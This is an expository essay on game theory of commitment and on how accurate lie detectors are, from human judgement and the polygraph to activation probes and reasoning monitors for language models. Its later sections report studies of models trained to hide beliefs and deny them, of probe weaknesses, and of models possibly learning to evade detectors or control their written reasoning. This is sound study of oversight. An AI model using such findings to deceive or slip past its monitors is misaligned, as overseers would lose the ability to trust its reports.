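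A small cost of looking can do more damage when the other side chooses from a wide range of actions. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including markets in which firms set prices or quantities, a small cost of observing the leader gives both players the same payoffs as if the leader's action were invisible. If the follower can predict the leader's action, it has no reason to pay to see it, so the leader can change the action unobserved. Commitment regains its value if players are somewhat error-prone, because the follower then has a reason to check what the leader did.

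In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain almost full cooperation even when checking each other's moves slightly reduces their payoff. *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* (Hino, 2020) proves this for a game in which players decide after each round whether to check what the other did. A player who doesn't check gets no signal or an inaccurate one.

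### Paying to simulate a partner

If B has A's source code, B can find out what A will do by running it, but this may take computing time. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn the action it will take.

In the deal between A and B, B gets 1 point by refusing and 0 by accepting when A plans to exploit. A simulation therefore saves B only 1 point, so L = 1 in the inspection formula. If a simulation costs 0.25 points, B simulates in 20% of deals and accepts the rest without checking, and A exploits in 25% of deals. A averages 5 points and B averages 3.75, both much better than the 1 point each would get if B could never trust A. At the same inspection cost, the company faced violations in only 5% of jobs, because each violation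 it caught saved it 5 points.

Kovařík and his colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players in this way whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the player it can simulate. They also show that in other games simulation can leave both worse off. For instance, a player might withdraw from a venture that would have benefited everyone because it fears that others will exploit its predictability.

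All this assumes that the simulation reveals what A will do. If A decides by a random draw made after B's simulation, B can learn the odds but not the result. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, by Kovařík, Conitzer and colleagues, finds that simulation may then no longer help in trust games.

In the deal between A and B, B is willing to accept as long as A exploits no more than 80% of the time, since B then averages at least 1, which is what it gets from refusing. If B always ran the simulation to see A's odds of exploiting, A would exploit exactly 80% of the time and average 5.8. B would then get 1 whether it accepted or refused, so it would gain nothing by paying for the simulation. But if B doesn't run it, A exploits every time. B therefore refuses, as it would if it couldn't simulate A at all, even though the simulation would show A's strategy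 with perfect accuracy.

The researchers found that simulation can still help if B can vary the level of trust instead of only accepting or refusing. B could then stake a little more for each reduction in the risk, which would give A a reason to reduce it. Simulation can also help if B insists on controlling the randomness in A's program. If the program draws its random numbers from a known starting value, a simulation with the same value produces the same decision.

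### When the partner changes after the reading

An accurate reading tells B what A intends at that moment. Huck and Müller, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, note that a valuable commitment has to be irreversible as well as reliably communicated. Suppose B reads A's current intention perfectly, but there is a 10% chance that A will be able to change course unnoticed after B has accepted. A can intend to honour the deal, pass the inspection, and then exploit B if the chance arises. On average, A earns 5.1 and B earns 4.5. B still does better by accepting than by refusing, but a more accurate reading wouldn't reduce B's loss, and the reading is worthless if A can always change course.

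B would do better to read A's whole strategy, including what A would do if such an opportunity arose. But a person may not have decided that yet. Someone can borrow money sincerely intending to repay it in June, then decide in May to keep it. Reading A's intentions later helps because A has less time to change them, but B usually has to hand over the money, the goods or the first day's help before A acts.

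A can also have someone else inspected in its place. A government might send an envoy who believes its promises. A flawless lie detector would correctly classify the envoy as sincere, so its hit rate for the government's deception would be zero. Similarly, a company could show B a cooperative program and then run a different one, or replace the program the next day. Tennenholtz's model excludes this by making the text that others read the same text that chooses the action. Outside the model, somebody has to guarantee that the inspected program is the one that runs, for example a neutral party who runs it and lets neither side alter it. Otherwise, B can't detect a replacement, even after reading every line of the original.

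If A can't be bound in advance, A could leave a deposit that B keeps if A breaks the deal. But someone then has to determine whether A broke it, which brings back noisy detection. As with fines between partners, false alarms wouldn't reduce the total payoff, but some people who kept their word would still lose their deposits.

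## How accurate lie detectors are, and what cooperation they could support

Real lie detectors can deter defection in a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0 if their hit rate h and false alarm rate f meet Block and Levine's condition that h be at least 1/5 + 4f/5. Honest players who act on every warning then average 5 − 4f, so false alarms still lower their payoff.

### Unaided judgement

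*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages that lasted just under a minute. On average, judges recognised 47.6% of lies (h = 0.48) and 61.3% of truths, so they mistook about 39% of truths for lies (f = 0.39).

The condition requires a hit rate of 0.51, so people fall slightly short. Honest players would average 3.45 points and a player who always defected would average 3.62. People would meet the condition if cooperating gave the partner about seven times what the cooperator gave up, instead of five times.

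More suspicious judges would also meet the condition, but at a high price. In studies where people caught more lies, they also disbelieved more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how readily people suspected a lie, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. The *odds ratio* measures this second ability. It is the odds of a warning about a liar divided by the odds of a warning about an honest person, and here it is about 1.44. If it stays the same as people become more suspicious, the condition becomes

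f ≥ 1/[4 × (odds ratio − 1)],

which gives 0.57. People would have to distrust 57% of honest partners to deter defection, and would lose the same share of the gain from cooperation.

Long-term partners with a perfect record of each other's conduct could make better use of such weak readings. Suppose they use a five-round penalty that costs a suspect 24 points, and impose it after slightly more than 47% of warnings. Players then don't gain on average by cheating in the last round. Honest players lose a little over 4 points in total, so they still average about 4.96 points per round over 100 rounds. This assumes that every way of cheating raises the chance of a warning by at least nine percentage points, as lying did on average in these studies.

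### Predicting a partner's choice

Judging a short message from a stranger is harder than judging somebody after a long conversation. In a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, then predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma. They knew about the game while they talked, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to appear cooperative.

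Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, pooled this experiment with five similar ones, including three of their own. Participants talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, so participants did better than Bond and DePaulo's judges, although in one experiment their predictions were no better than chance. The researchers left out participants who openly promised to defect, because their partners always predicted this correctly.

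They don't report f and h separately. With an odds ratio of 2.19, the condition holds if f is at least 0.21, in which case h is at least 0.37 and honest players average at most 4.16. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.34, where f would have to be at least 0.73, to 3.57, where f would have to be at least 0.10. Participants also tended to predict more cooperation than occurred, which suggests that they raised few false alarms but missed many defectors. The results therefore don't show whether people's actual readings would deter defection.

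They would almost certainly not have done so in the game Frank and his colleagues used. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A player who cooperated therefore gave up 1 to add only 2 to the partner's payoff. At the pooled accuracy, players would have had to distrust 84% of cooperators to deter defection. Many of those who cooperated probably had some other reason.

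### The polygraph

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person was lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, mainly for use in security screening.

Its committee analysed 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, most of them about mock crimes. It summarised each set with an accuracy index, the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The median was 0.86 for the laboratory sets and 0.89 for seven sets from real investigations.

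Where examiners falsely accused about 10% of honest people, they caught between 43% and 100% of liars, depending on the study. Where they falsely accused about 30%, they caught between 64% and 100%. The table includes the lowest share of liars caught in each case and two settings from the committee's screening example.

| Polygraph result | f | h | h required | Honest player's average | Defector's average |
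|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hit rate at about 10% false alarms | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 4.60 | 3.85 |
| Lowest hit rate at about 30% false alarms | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 3.80 | 2.80 |
| Screening example, sensitive setting | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 4.36 | 2.00 |
| Screening example, strict setting | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.203 | 4.98 | 5.00 |

Even the weakest laboratory results at these false alarm rates comfortably meet the condition. Only the strict screening setting falls short, by a tiny margin.

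### Why screening is harder than deterrence

In the screening example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies, and the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the committee expects real tests to achieve. At the sensitive setting, 1,606 employees fail the test, and only 8 of them, about one in 200, are spies. At the strict setting, 41 employees fail, including 2 spies, and the other 8 spies pass. The committee concluded that the test isn't accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees.

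The same instrument could support a cooperative pact, because deterrence doesn't depend on how rare defectors are. At the sensitive setting, a player deciding whether to defect compares an 80% chance of a warning after defecting with a 16% chance after cooperating, and these chances are the same whether one player in ten defects or one in a thousand. But a screening agency has to decide which of the people who failed are spies, and the chance that someone who failed is a spy depends heavily on how common spies are, by Bayes' rule.

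Errors are also more serious in screening for spies than in the game. In a single meeting, a false warning and an undetected defector each take 5 points from an honest player. At the sensitive setting, players bound by a code of conduct would need to act on only 30% of warnings, and would lose 0.19 points on average. If 10 players in 10,000 defected regardless, the others would barely be affected. But a false accusation of spying can end a career, and a single undetected spy can do enormous damage, so an agency can't treat either error as a small average loss.

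Agencies can also use polygraphs for deterrence. The National Research Council's committee thought screening probably discourages some security violations and prompts some confessions, but attributed this to people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy. Capraro and Halpern's players likewise cooperate because they believe others can detect their intentions. The committee warned, however, that officials who share this belief in the test may relax other precautions.

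The polygraph would probably be less accurate in a pact than in the laboratory. Nearly all the laboratory figures concern specific past acts, such as whether somebody took an object, while a pact requires judging what somebody will do. The National Research Council also expected real investigations to produce more errors than the published studies. Medical tests usually perform worse in everyday use than in their first trials, where experts test patients with clear-cut conditions. In real investigations, examiners often know the evidence beforehand, which can influence the result and make the test look more accurate than it is.

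A pact can hold despite some of these errors. At a false alarm rate of 0.16, the hit rate could fall from 0.80 to 0.33 before a party would do better by defecting.

### Lie detectors for AI models

Researchers can look for lies inside a language model in ways they can't with people. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from honest and dishonest answers. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and flags an answer as dishonest if the sum exceeds a threshold. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so another model can read this text and judge whether the answer is a lie.

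Probes work well on some models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could distinguish deceptive from honest arguments that models had written. On the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason.

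Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting it lowered the hit rate to 73.2%, which is still far above the 21% that a pact would require at this false alarm rate.

These results come from models that researchers had told to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute asked whether detectors also work when training has made a model lie without being told to. They first tested 31 models on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One, for example, believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into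 French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of h and 1 − f, so h − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The pact's condition holds exactly when h − f is at least (1 − f)/5. Since (1 − f)/5 is never more than 0.2, a balanced accuracy of 0.6 is always enough.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | h − f, trained to lie |
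|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |

All three detectors would support a pact with models that had been told to lie, but only the "did you lie?" probe would support one with models trained to lie. The first probe would meet the condition only if it wrongly flagged at least 80% of honest answers as lies.

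The first probe could still partly distinguish the trained lies from honest answers. Given one of each, it scored the lie higher about 75% of the time, down from 91% for models told to lie. Its balanced accuracy fell much further, which suggests that its threshold was poorly suited to the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues had set the detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Known examples of such lies would help in choosing a better threshold, but a player facing an unfamiliar partner rarely has any.

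A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, or an h − f of 0.64. However, to make sure that a model believed the opposite of what it said, Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which its reasoning revealed the belief. This favoured the judge, which might not have such evidence elsewhere.

Written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produces an answer. The researchers had trained the models on examples of reasoning, so the models might have learned to write about a hidden belief without using it. To check, they gave the gender models new tasks in which the belief was useful but nobody asked about it. The models built on the newer of two base models acted on the belief in 78% of cases, which suggests they held it. The researchers hadn't told any model to hide its intentions from a reader. They expect reading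 the reasoning to become harder if more capable models are better at controlling what they write.

Among models told to lie, all four detectors were more accurate on the more capable ones. Cooney and colleagues don't know whether this also holds for models trained to lie. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful as one of several tools. A safety claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" is closer to screening for spies than to a pact, because it requires near certainty about one model. A pact requires only that a liar usually loses more than it gains.

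### Errors that repetition removes

If errors are independent, players can test the same partner several times and combine the results. Suppose A takes five polygraph tests, each with f = 0.16 and h = 0.80, and B treats A as a liar only if A fails at least three. The false alarm rate then falls to 0.03 and the hit rate rises to 0.94.

Even unaided judgement becomes useful if enough people judge independently. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, about 39 out of 100 judges would suspect an honest speaker and about 48 would suspect a liar. If the group counted a speaker as a liar whenever at least 44 judges were suspicious, f would be about 0.16 and h about 0.79, matching the polygraph in the screening example.

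People watching the same speaker tend to make the same mistakes. Bond and DePaulo describe a widespread stereotype of liars as anxious people who fidget and avoid eye contact. An honest person who does these things will look guilty to most judges. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people also strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. Adding more judges who share these associations doesn't help a nervous or awkward speaker.

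The polygraph has a similar problem. The National Research Council gives the example of truthful people who fail because the test makes them very anxious. Members of stigmatised groups, and people who know that others think they are guilty, may also show the responses that examiners expect from liars. Such people may fail every time, so a test can be *reliable* (it gives the same result when repeated) without being *valid* (it measures what it is supposed to measure).

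Suppose 8% of honest people always fail, and random errors among the rest bring the false alarm rate to 16%. Requiring three failures in five tests would reduce the rate to just under 9%, but more tests could not bring it below 8%.

Systematic errors also weaken deterrence in a way that average error rates hide, because each player cares about their own chance of a warning. An honest person who always fails the test has nothing more to lose by defecting, and would save the cost of cooperating. The same is true of a liar who is calm enough to pass every time. A pact could therefore meet the condition on average while giving both of these people a reason to defect.

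### Probes that measure the wrong thing

A probe gives the same score each time it processes the same activations, so running it again can't correct a mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) investigated what earlier probes had learned to recognise, using 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, in which it gave false answers.

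With one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes rated the true answer as more honest than the false one 86–94% of the time. But a probe could achieve this just by detecting the instruction to play a role. To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction. The "did you lie?" probe then fell from 90% to 33%, worse than guessing. A probe trained on Cooney and colleagues' trivia-style contrast between honest and dishonest instructions might not have done better, since another probe trained with such instructions fell from 86% to 44%. Only two of the earlier probes that had done well stayed close to their original scores.

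Another test checked whether probes mistake following instructions for honesty. The model was asked to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, one of them 97% of the time. The exception got some of the other tests backwards. When telling the truth means disobeying an instruction, the probes that failed this test would flag honest answers more often than lies, so h would be lower than f.

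The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 98% when both answers followed the same role-play instruction and made no errors in the obedience test. But they had designed its training to prevent this kind of confusion, and they expect other kinds to remain. With another model, the "did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 17% when both answers followed the role-play instruction.

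Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even if the model is only playing a role. But if the role determines what the model will do, a probe that follows the role's beliefs may be more useful to someone who wants to cooperate with the model.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier findings that linear probes often mistake negation for lying, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity. It also notes that detectors that work on one type of lie often fail on others, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

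For deterrence, a detector's weakest result matters more than its average, because a partner who can choose how to deceive will choose the kind of lie it is worst at detecting. Combining detectors can help if their weaknesses differ, but not if they were all trained on examples with the same flaw. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other methods, as doctors do with medical tests, but found no serious studies of how well this works.

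### When subjects adapt

Most of these figures come from people and models that weren't trying to defeat a particular detector. The polygraph studies used people without training in countermeasures. Yet people can deliberately alter all the responses a polygraph measures, and in some laboratory studies liars did avoid detection. The National Research Council's committee was most concerned about people who pose serious security threats, and a test may work worst on them because they have the motive and resources to prepare.

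We can learn little from a lie detector's average accuracy in a study about the people who can beat it. If a polygraph catches 80% of liars overall but one liar in ten knows how to beat it, the test doesn't deter that person at all, and the average hardly reflects this. Once others learn the same technique, the average falls too.

People are likely to put more effort into deception when they can gain more from it. Someone who expects to play one prisoner's dilemma can gain only a few points by deceiving the partner, which may not be worth any preparation. A swindler who meets hundreds of strangers can use the same skill each time. Partners can respond by improving their detectors, but *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* points out that either side may gain an advantage in such an arms race.

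Honest people might also adapt, for example by learning to stay calm, which would reduce false alarms. The National Research Council's committee found no research on whether innocent people can improve their chances of passing in this way.

Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models to evade their detectors, though they consider this an important next step. The measured hit rates therefore describe only models without such training. The detectors could catch a much smaller share of lies from a model that has learned to evade them, even if they still work well on the original test questions.
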